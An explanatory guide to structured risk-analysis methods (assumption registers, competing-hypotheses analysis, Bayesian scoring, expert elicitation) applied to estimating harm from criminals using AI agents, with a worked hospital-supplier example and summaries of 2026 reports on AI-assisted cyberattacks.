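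The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical. It finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' capabilities, and argues that many feared threats are based on worst-case speculation. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That record is a good reason to doubt elaborate scenarios, but it will be less reassuring if AI agents gain these qualities. Open-weight models are already accessible, so the disagreement is largely about how reliable they are for unskilled users.

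A team can use the pre-mortem to find pathways to draw and the sceptical article to find reasons for giving some of them a low probability.

### Little evidence that either technique works

Neither key-assumptions checks nor pre-mortems have much direct evidence behind them. In their 2016 review, Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether particular structured techniques reduce the errors they are supposed to reduce. None of the few relevant studies they list is specifically about either technique. Assumptions checks are also hard to study after the fact, because a reviewer often can't tell from a finished paper which analysts did one.

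Some of the most closely related evidence is discouraging. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. A pre-mortem also asks people to imagine a disaster, and a vivid story could easily make them overestimate the disaster's probability. Heuer and Pherson have objected that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict. Their objection suggests that the hospital team could sensibly use a pre-mortem to add boxes and arrows, but should never change a probability during the session.

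Experiments on pre-mortems have mostly measured how many reasons people can list or how far their confidence in a plan falls. Neither result shows better judgement, since people can also lose confidence in a good plan. The fault-tree experiments show that people overlook missing branches, but not that a pre-mortem helps to find them. To test this directly, researchers could remove a known pathway from a diagram, ask half the teams to do a pre-mortem and the other half to review the diagram for the same length of time, and count how many teams in each group found the gap.

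Until someone does this, the best argument for the two techniques is that a team can do both in an afternoon, and finding one missing pathway could matter more than weeks spent refining the others. The main risk is that members treat the list as a form to fill in. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help when they become "box-checking exercises".

### Keeping an assumption register

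The results of a check soon go out of date. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models depend on many assumptions, such as how often attackers attempt an attack, how much skill each step requires, how well defences work, and how far an AI model's abilities translate into uplift. Modellers usually build these in at the start, and any of them may later become false. Participants in the 2026 workshop recommended recording each assumption with its evidence and a confidence level, so that whoever maintains the risk model knows which assumptions to recheck when new information arrives.

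Analysts in other fields already keep such records. Best Practice and Impact's *Sample assumptions log* includes the assumption that all British universities report data to the national agency for higher education statistics. The entry lists the basis for the assumption (confirmation from the data provider and a check against a list of universities), a named person, ratings, and dates three months apart.

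The hospital team's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Confidence | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals can't get an equally good agent elsewhere | AI specialist | Tests of current open-weight models | Low | An open-weight model matches this agent on the team's own tests |
| Criminals would want to attack the supplier | Criminal investigator | Past cases | Medium | A gang attacks a shared supplier in another industry |
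| Intruders gain more from AI than defenders do | Security specialist | A few incident reports | Medium | The supplier starts using a defensive agent |
| Hospitals can't switch supplier within a month | Hospital manager | Contracts and a recent drill | High | A second supplier signs an emergency agreement |
| An intrusion contained within three days can't cause $1 billion in losses | Hospital manager | Costs of past shutdowns | Medium | A short intrusion anywhere leads to weeks of closures |
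| No pathway outside the diagram adds much to the risk | The member assigned to argue against the group | One pre-mortem | Low | A large hospital loss that doesn't fit the diagram |

The owner of an assumption watches for its trigger and tells the others when it happens, but doesn't have to defend the assumption. This requires access to the right information. Participants in the workshop named incident databases, threat reports and records of how people use AI models as useful sources. The usage records belong to the developers, so an outside team may need a developer's employee to report on them, even if that person has no say in the estimates.

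Jackson and colleagues suggest four general triggers for updating a threat model: the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new test results, or the failure of a core assumption. Reviewing only at fixed dates leaves a threat model out of date when events move quickly, and wastes effort when nothing has changed. But a team can also miss a trigger, especially a vague one. People can argue about what counts as "a much stronger model", so a score on a named set of tests is a clearer trigger. Regular reviews, perhaps every three months, are still useful in case nobody noticed a change.

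One event may affect several assumptions at once. A powerful new open-weight model would give criminals a substitute for the agent, and could also help intruders more than defenders, or the reverse. So when a trigger occurs, the team should review the whole register, not just the row that lists the trigger. If an assumption's owner has left and nobody has taken over, the team should lower its confidence in that assumption until someone rechecks it.

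## Weighing rival explanations against the evidence

News that triggers a review of the register often has several possible explanations. In autumn 2026, for example, reported cyberattacks rose sharply, and the hospital team would need to know why before it changed its diagram. If AI had made existing criminals more productive, the same groups would attempt more intrusions each month. If AI had enabled attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before, the team would have to allow for new groups, perhaps with different motives. If organisations had simply become better at noticing and reporting attacks, the danger to hospitals might not have changed.

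Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for questions like this, and American and British intelligence agencies teach it to their analysts. Researchers have tested it in a few experiments, mostly with disappointing results.

### The eight steps of ACH

1. List all the plausible explanations, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments that bear on them, including assumptions.
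3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and look for gaps.
5. Add up the ratings against each explanation, and tentatively prefer the one with the least against it.
6. Check how the conclusion would change if a few important items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
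7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the rejected ones.
8. List future events that would favour one explanation over another.

Ratings usually run from −2 (very inconsistent) to 2 (very consistent), with 0 for neutral. In step 5, analysts add up only the negative ratings. Some versions also weight them. In the software version that Karvetski and Mandel (2020) imitate in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, a "very inconsistent" rating counts for four points if the evidence is high in both credibility and relevance, and one point if it is low in both.

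Heuer wanted analysts to consider one item of evidence at a time because people tend to choose a favourite explanation early and then look for support, a habit known as confirmation bias. Evidence that fits every explanation can seem to support the favourite until the analyst checks it against the others.

### Why reported attacks rose in autumn 2026

ACH works best with explanations that exclude one another, but all three of the team's explanations could be partly true. The team can instead ask which one was the main cause.

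On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. The NCSC said this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. It also said the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to".

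Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. The regulator's figures cover all unauthorised access, whether or not the attackers used AI, and exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

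On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

The hospital team might rate this evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Existing attackers became more productive | AI brought in new attackers | Detection and reporting improved |
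|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC: AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| NCSC: the tools give typical attackers no new capability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan: daily breach reports rose about fivefold in October | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| FBI: AI-enabled campaigns have targeted government and law enforcement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of negative ratings | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Under step 4, the team has left out the NCSC's remark that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, because that would probably be true whichever explanation was right.

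Better reporting gets a −1 for the Japanese figures because companies seldom improve their reporting fivefold within weeks. The regulator had not released preliminary figures of this kind before, but releasing them did not change how many reports companies had filed.

The team can now tentatively reject better reporting as the main cause. But the explanations of existing attackers and new attackers are tied at zero because nothing in the table contradicts either one. The ratings that would separate them are all positive, and ACH leaves positive ratings out of the total.

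### Scoring the same evidence by likelihood

The team can instead ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were the main cause. It writes the answers as probabilities and multiplies them. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

P(explanation given the evidence) is proportional to P(explanation) × P(item 1 given the explanation) × P(item 2 given the explanation) × …

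The probabilities below are invented, like the ratings above, but each one is a judgement that a member could defend or attack.

| Main cause | NCSC: marked rise | NCSC: no new capability | Japan: fivefold jump | FBI: government targets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1008 |
| New attackers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0288 |
| Better reporting | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0072 |

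Only the ratios within each column matter, so the team doesn't need to know exactly how surprising the Japanese jump was. The products are in the ratio 14 to 4 to 1. If the team considered the explanations equally likely before looking at the evidence, it should now assign 74% to existing attackers, 21% to new attackers and 5% to better reporting.

Both methods count against better reporting as the explanation, but only scoring by likelihood breaks the tie between new and existing attackers. If newcomers were the main cause, the NCSC would probably have stressed that people could now do things they couldn't do before. Newcomers also seem less likely than established groups to attack governments and police forces. This evidence doesn't contradict the new-attacker explanation, so it didn't affect the ACH totals, but it is more likely if existing attackers were the main cause.

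Other evidence favors new attackers as the main cause. In November the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a freely available program that connects AI models to hacking tools. According to the alert, quoted in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), the program lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Suppose the team considers such a statement twice as likely if new attackers were the main cause as under either of the other explanations. The ratio then becomes 14 to 8 to 1, and the probability of new attackers rises from 21% to 35%.

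The FBI was describing what the program makes possible, though, and the alert doesn't show how many users are beginners. Some clearly aren't, since iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists two campaigns that security companies attribute to groups linked to China. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, American officials also increasingly suspect Chinese-affiliated hackers of several recent intrusions into US government systems, but US agencies have not confirmed this and China denies it.

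iAfrica also mentions seven people whom South Korean police arrested over attacks on more than 90 organisations. If these seven had never attacked anyone before, the case would be good evidence for new attackers. For step 8, the team could therefore watch how many of the people arrested for AI-assisted attacks have no earlier record of hacking.

The team may also have been wrong to look for one main cause. Martin reports that the AI tools are "noisy", which makes them easy for defenders to detect. If existing attackers switched to them, they might attack more often and get caught more often, in which case reported attacks would rise faster than actual attacks. The team could add this combination as a fourth explanation.

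### What goes wrong when support doesn't count

David Mandel, a defence scientist who has run several experiments on ACH, and two colleagues show the problem with a simple example. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for explanation A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for explanation B. Under the rules of ACH, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B wins, although four of the five items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B.

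To see how large the error could be, suppose ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. The five items together are then nearly three times as likely under A as under B.

The rule probably comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white". But Mandel and his colleagues point out that analysts rarely deal with universal claims. No single fact could rule out the idea that new attackers caused most of the rise in autumn 2026, so the team has to weigh evidence on both sides.

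Adding up ratings is also unreliable because people use the scale differently. Mandel's group imagine three analysts who agree that five items of evidence count mildly against explanation A and three count more strongly against explanation B. Each analyst gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. But they disagree about how strong evidence must be to rate a −2. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. One who rarely uses it gives B a total of −3 and prefers B. The third gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so A and B tie.

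The philosopher Tim van Gelder has a more basic objection, that evidence is consistent or inconsistent with an explanation only in combination with other assumptions. The Japanese figures count against better reporting as an explanation only if companies didn't start looking harder for breaches in October. The team should add that assumption to its register.

### Starting probabilities and related evidence

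The likelihood calculation above started with all three explanations equally likely, which is rarely right. An analyst should begin with a base rate for each one, meaning how often that kind of explanation has been correct in similar cases. Suppose better reporting had been the main cause of half of past jumps in reported attacks, and each of the other two causes had accounted for a quarter. With the same evidence, the probabilities would then be 70% for existing attackers, 20% for new attackers and 10% for better reporting. An analyst who follows ACH exactly will leave out base rates, because it has no step for them.

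Base rates also help a team interpret vague statements such as "a marked rise". In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks. It had to help with 337 of them and considered 80 nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Once the agency publishes figures for the autumn, the team can compare them with these.

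Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the explanation, and the items in the table probably aren't. Two of them come from the same NCSC post, and Artex appears in both British and American accounts of the autumn's attacks, so the NCSC and the FBI may be partly describing the same campaigns. If the team decided that the FBI's December warning added nothing new, the ratio would fall from 14:4:1 to 7:4:1, and the probability of the existing attackers explanation would be 58%.

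Adding the agency's annual review as a separate item would make the problem worse. The review judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)). Its agreement with the November post adds little support because it largely repeats the same agency's opinion, which the team should count once.

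The Japanese reports may overlap too. *Double Trouble* points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. In October, attackers used a backup provider called ConnectWise to try to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, and investigators found at least 162 compromised, according to iAfrica. If every victim filed a report, a regulator would receive at least 162 reports of one intrusion. The hospital team should take this risk of overcounting seriously because its diagram also depends on a shared supplier.

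Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) gives analysts no guidance on how to handle items of evidence that are related to each other, and may encourage them to ignore the relationship. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent. Making the duplication more obvious strengthened this tendency. A table with one row per item of evidence may lead people to fill in each row without thinking about the others.

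### Trials of ACH

In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published a trial with 50 UK intelligence analysts, who averaged just over a year's experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, and trained the others only after the experiment. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes an invented detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, from 5% to 45%, and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answers.

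The ACH group's probabilities were off by 0.26 on average (26 percentage points), and the other group's by 0.21. Random guesses would have been off by 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from ACH being 0.02 better to 0.11 worse, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH does harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely on this problem.

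ACH users were much better at judging which traits helped tell the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the group without ACH. But this did not help them with the final answer. In the group without ACH, analysts who judged usefulness well also gave more accurate probabilities. Among ACH users there was almost no such relationship, perhaps because ACH helps people examine evidence but combines it poorly.

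Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then studied the notes the same analysts had written while working. Most of the ACH group had not followed the rule about counting only contrary evidence, so that rule can't fully explain the poor results. ACH users also made less use of the tribes' shares of the population. 80% of the analysts without ACH had drawn up a similar table unprompted, so the trial partly compared two ways of using a table.

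Because critics could object that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer material. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, with wording such as "likely", and claims from two informants, graded for reliability on a scale NATO uses. Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate what each person ought to conclude.

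For example, suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and thinks one informant is right 55% of the time and the other 95%. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist, so the probability of that starts at 75%. If the weak informant agrees, it rises to 79%. If the strong informant then says the suspect is a gang member, it falls to 16%.

ACH gave no advantage on any measure. In both groups, the probabilities of the two possibilities added up to between 113% and 121% on average, when they should have added up to 100%. Participants' answers also stayed much closer to 50% than their own assumptions implied. On mirror-image cases, the ACH group was slightly less consistent, with answers that differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 in the other group, though this result was borderline. ACH users also gave worthless evidence about a third as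 much weight as conclusive evidence. However, the participants weren't analysts and had only brief instructions in ACH. The cases also had no correct solutions, so the study measured the coherence of answers rather than their accuracy.

None of these trials tested a language model. A team that asks one to fill in an ACH table could check its ratings with the mirror-image cases, by swapping the explanations and the evidence and seeing whether the ratings swap too.

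In an experiment published in 2024, 161 staff and students at a UK university received the same information in a standard ACH table, in a table with the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns, or as text. People who saw the explanations in rows were the least likely to rely on supporting evidence alone, possibly because they could read everything about one explanation across a single row, as in the likelihood table above.

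To test for confirmation bias, the same researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave standard ACH tables to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides without any training in ACH, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. So confirmation bias, which Heuer designed ACH to solve, was less common than he had feared. The researchers also varied the credibility of some of the evidence. Nearly all the people who weighed both sides changed their answers to match, but only a third of those who counted contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires, did so. That figure is very uncertain because the group had only about nine members.

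A later review of six experiments concluded that ACH brings little or no overall benefit and may do harm, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel co-wrote the review and took part in at least three of the experiments, so these findings aren't fully independent of one another either. But other researchers have reached similar results. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, and a trial with 191 law students found that it made no difference to how they judged a suspect's guilt.

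### The case for structured techniques

Some evidence favors ACH. In a 2008 experiment, Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias in people who weren't analysts, but not in analysts. The experiment had only 24 participants in four conditions, too few for either finding to be reliable. In a 2017 review, Coulthart judged ACH effective and its evidence base "highly credible". Mandel and his colleagues reject that conclusion because the underlying studies were weak.

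Other structured methods have better results. The teams that used BARD, the software for building Bayesian networks, did much better than individuals without it. Brief training can also help. In a 2015 study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, Mandel asked analysts for the probabilities of two explanations and then asked which one was correct. Before training, 53% chose the explanation they had rated more probable in all eight problems, and 83% did after a short course in Bayesian reasoning that used tree diagrams to divide up imagined cases. Unlike ACH, BARD and the course both teach people to combine evidence by the rules of probability.

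Defenders of ACH also say that critics judge it by the wrong standard. The table lets a reader see which ratings led to the conclusion and challenge them. This is an advantage over an unexplained opinion, but a table of likelihoods has the same advantage.

Heuer also argued that a shared table helps a team see exactly where its members disagree. If one member of the hospital team gives new attackers a 0 for the NCSC's remark about capability and another gives them a −2, they can discuss why their scores differ. Mandel's trials tested people working alone, so they can't show whether a shared table helps teams in this way.

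Finally, defenders object that the test problems are artificial, since real analysts seldom know all the possible explanations or have exact figures. Mandel and his colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should work better on harder problems. Their reply is reasonable, but the researchers supplied the explanations in these trials, so the trials could not test whether ACH helps people think of ones they would otherwise have missed. Finding those extra explanations could be the most valuable step for a team worried about missing pathways.

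### Correcting and averaging the answers

The 2018 trial suggests a cheap alternative to ACH, which is to let analysts judge as they like and then correct their answers with arithmetic. Agencies that did this would not be relying on intuition alone, which supporters of ACH often warn against.

The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up correctly. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the researchers would take five points off each. Across both groups, this correction reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all the difference between the groups. A simpler correction, dividing each answer by the analyst's total, reduced the error to 0.13.

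The researchers then averaged the answers of all 50 analysts after applying the first kind of correction, which reduced the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount because extreme guesses cancel out, so part of this gain doesn't depend on what the analysts knew. But averaging the analysts' answers also helped to put the tribes in the right order of probability, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts did have some knowledge to pool. All these figures come from a single problem, and the gains could be larger or smaller on others.

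The hospital team can do the same with the autumn attacks. Suppose three members privately write down these probabilities:

| Member | Existing attackers | New attackers | Better reporting | Total | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 70% | 40% | 20% | 130% | 54%, 31%, 15% |
| Security specialist | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Hospital manager | 90% | 60% | 30% | 180% | 50%, 33%, 17% |

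The members' averages are 55% for existing attackers, 31% for new attackers and 14% for better reporting. For existing attackers, the figure calculated from the likelihood table was 74%. The members may have changed their minds too little, as Karvetski and Mandel's participants did, or they may have allowed for the overlap between the NCSC and the FBI, which would bring the calculated figure down to 58%. The team should find out which explanation is right before it uses either the 55% or the 74%.

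The team may not need to settle the question before reviewing its register. Artex has no AI model of its own, so attackers have to connect it to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that most of the attacker-controlled copies the FBI examined used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. Whether the users are experienced criminals or beginners, this weakens the team's assumption that criminals can't get an equally good agent elsewhere.

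## Putting probabilities on the pathways

If criminals can get a good agent elsewhere, withholding this one will prevent fewer losses. The hospital diagram doesn't show how many fewer, so the team needs probabilities to find out.

Many teams can stop at the diagram. It is enough for finding an undefended step, choosing which tests to run next, or checking whether a proposed safeguard acts on the pathway. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue for numbers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), but agree that the diagram is useful without them. For example, a diagram may show that one AI capability opens several pathways, so that developers know where to concentrate their safeguards.

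A team needs numbers when a decision depends on the size of the risk. A regulator can't tell from a diagram alone whether a risk exceeds a limit of 1% a year. Numbers also make mistakes easier to detect. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome, but if a team predicts that AI will multiply yearly damage by ten and the damage stays flat, the team has to review its model.

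### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose the team settles on these invented estimates for the year after the agent's release:

| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: criminal groups have a capable agent | | 50% |
| B: an intrusion reaches the shared supplier | With the agent | 40% |
| | Without it | 5% |
| C: defenders fail to contain the intrusion in time | With the agent | 50% |
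| | Without it | 10% |
| D: losses exceed $1 billion | After C | 20% |

C can't happen without B. For now, the team also assumes that D can't happen without C. It can then calculate the risk separately for years with and without the agent:

With the agent: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

Without the agent: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0005

The total is 2.05%. It would be 4% if criminals were certain to have a capable agent and 0.1% if they were certain not to.

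The team can now compare safeguards. Suppose substitutes are so easy to find that withholding this agent lowers the probability of A only from 50% to 45%. The yearly risk would then fall to about 1.9%. A second supplier that halves the probability of D after C would instead lower the risk to about 1.0%, a reduction roughly five times as large.

A hurried member might average the estimates for each step and multiply the averages. The average for B is 22.5%, halfway between 40% and 5%, and the average for C appears to be 30%, halfway between 50% and 10%. This gives 0.225 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.35%, which is a third too low.

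The mistake is in the 30%, which gives equal weight to years with and without the agent. Criminals have the agent in half of all years, but in eight-ninths of the years with an intrusion, because the agent makes intrusions more common. The correct average for C is therefore 8/9 × 50% + 1/9 × 10%, or about 46%, which brings the total back to 2.05%. Multiplying averages is safe only if A does not influence both B and C.

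Leaving out a pathway can matter even more. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a dishonest employee causes the same loss, independently of the other events. The chance of avoiding the loss is then 0.9795 × 0.99, so the chance of the loss is about 3.0%. Leaving out the employee would understate the risk by about a third.

### Collecting estimates with the IDEA protocol

Most of the probabilities for an event that has never happened have to come from people's judgement. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining such judgements. The IDEA protocol is one version that suits a small team. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011.

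Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four stages:

1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify what the questions mean, and each privately writes down a first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows them one another's estimates. They compare evidence and find out whether they understood the questions in the same way, without having to agree.
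3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

For the probability of a single event, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes experts think about reasons for extreme values before they become attached to one number. For quantities such as dollar amounts, the facilitator also asks how sure the experts are that the true value lies between their two limits. If an expert says 70% for ten such questions, the true value should lie between the limits in about seven of them.

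Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies where possible, because people interpret them more consistently. The hospital team's facilitator could say, "Imagine 100 suppliers like this one, each facing criminals who have this agent for a year. How many would suffer an intrusion?" The security specialist might answer at least 15, at most 60, and probably 40.

In person, experts can answer perhaps 15 to 20 questions a day before they tire. The hospital team has only six questions, but it still needs to prepare carefully. Hemming and colleagues have found that preparation takes two weeks to four months, depending on how well defined the questions are.

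They also suggest withholding background data until after the first round, since experts tend to anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one. Some first estimates will be poorly informed as a result, but this is acceptable for the hospital team because members can correct them in the second round.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used the IDEA protocol in the method it published in December 2025. Murray and most of the paper's other authors work there. The method has six steps:

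1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, and they kept a few that were realistic and representative.
2. **Divide each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Analysts divide the chance of success further, into the steps of an attack.
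3. **Set a baseline.** They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and a specialist's review.
4. **Choose indicators.** They pick benchmarks whose tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
5. **Estimate uplift.** Experts say how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
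6. **Simulate.** Analysts turn each expert's answers into probability distributions and combine them by computer.

Multiplying the factors in step 2 gives the expected damage per year. For example, ten groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 7.5%, the damage would triple. Analysts who estimate the factors separately can see whether AI mainly makes attacks more frequent or more effective.

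To test the review in step 3, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist. The specialist objected to all three, which is reassuring, but the test used only one reviewer and did not cover missing steps.

In step 6, analysts fit a curve to each answer. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, with a mean of

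(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If a gang makes at least two attempts a year, at most 18, and most likely four, the mean is six because the high values raise it. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws one value from each curve, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

Each draw uses only one expert's answers, because people who think the agent is powerful tend to give high answers at every step, and averaging one step at a time ignores this correlation. Suppose two members of the hospital team consider a year in which criminals have the agent. One puts the chance of an intrusion at 60% and the chance that defenders then fail to contain it at 80%. The other says 20% for both. Multiplying the averages for the two steps, 40% and 50%, gives a 20% chance of an uncontained intrusion. But the first member's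 own answers imply a 48% chance and the second's imply 4%, which average to 26%.

The fitted curves may look more scientific than they are. Hemming and colleagues point out that the IDEA questions were not designed to produce full distributions and that there is no standard way to fit them. An expert's "best guess" could be a mean, median or most likely value, and SaferAI treats it as the most likely value. If the expert in the last example had given the mean, the curve would overstate the number of attempts by half.

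SaferAI also simplified in ways that affect the hospital question:

- It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, as if the probability of A were 100%.
- It adds nothing for pathways outside the model, such as the dishonest employee.
- It holds defences constant, although defenders will use AI too.
- It doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a more reliable crime would attract more criminals.
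- It estimates average yearly damage, and probably misses some of the risk from rare, enormous losses.

The last of these matters most to a regulator who wants to know the chance that losses will exceed $1 billion. Two scenarios with the same average damage could have very different chances of exceeding that amount.

### The pilot that split in two

SaferAI had already tried to turn benchmark results into probabilities in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI, a figure from professional forecasters.

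The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each of the five. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI could reliably solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They had 15 minutes per task, including a short discussion.

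Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left three in one discussion group and two in the other. These are the averages of the five experts' final estimates:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
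| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Overall, the researchers concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. For the hardest task, the five experts' estimates average 58%, but every estimate is at least 12 points away from that average.

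Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles, and that using AI well is itself a rare skill. Testing AI on more puzzles can't resolve this crux. A better test would be an uplift study, in which researchers compare people's performance on realistic tasks with and without AI.

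The split also shows why a small team's agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that it is right. The members of each group talked only among themselves and moved towards one another. One member of Group A went from 40% to 55% on the fourth task after hearing the others. SaferAI would have found near agreement on about 72% if it had run only Group A, and exact agreement on 38% if it had run only Group B. A hospital team of six is just one such group, so if it can find enough people, it should split them into two groups and compare the results.

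The design may have influenced the estimates too. The experts saw the 25% baseline before they gave any estimate, and Group B's estimates stayed close to it. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The full method needs far more estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and those nine covered just one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Even this required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers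 had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The nine humans disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit.

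The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave unusual answers without seeming any less sure of them. One expert estimated that, with AI, a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without looking at the baseline.

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It increased the most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios.

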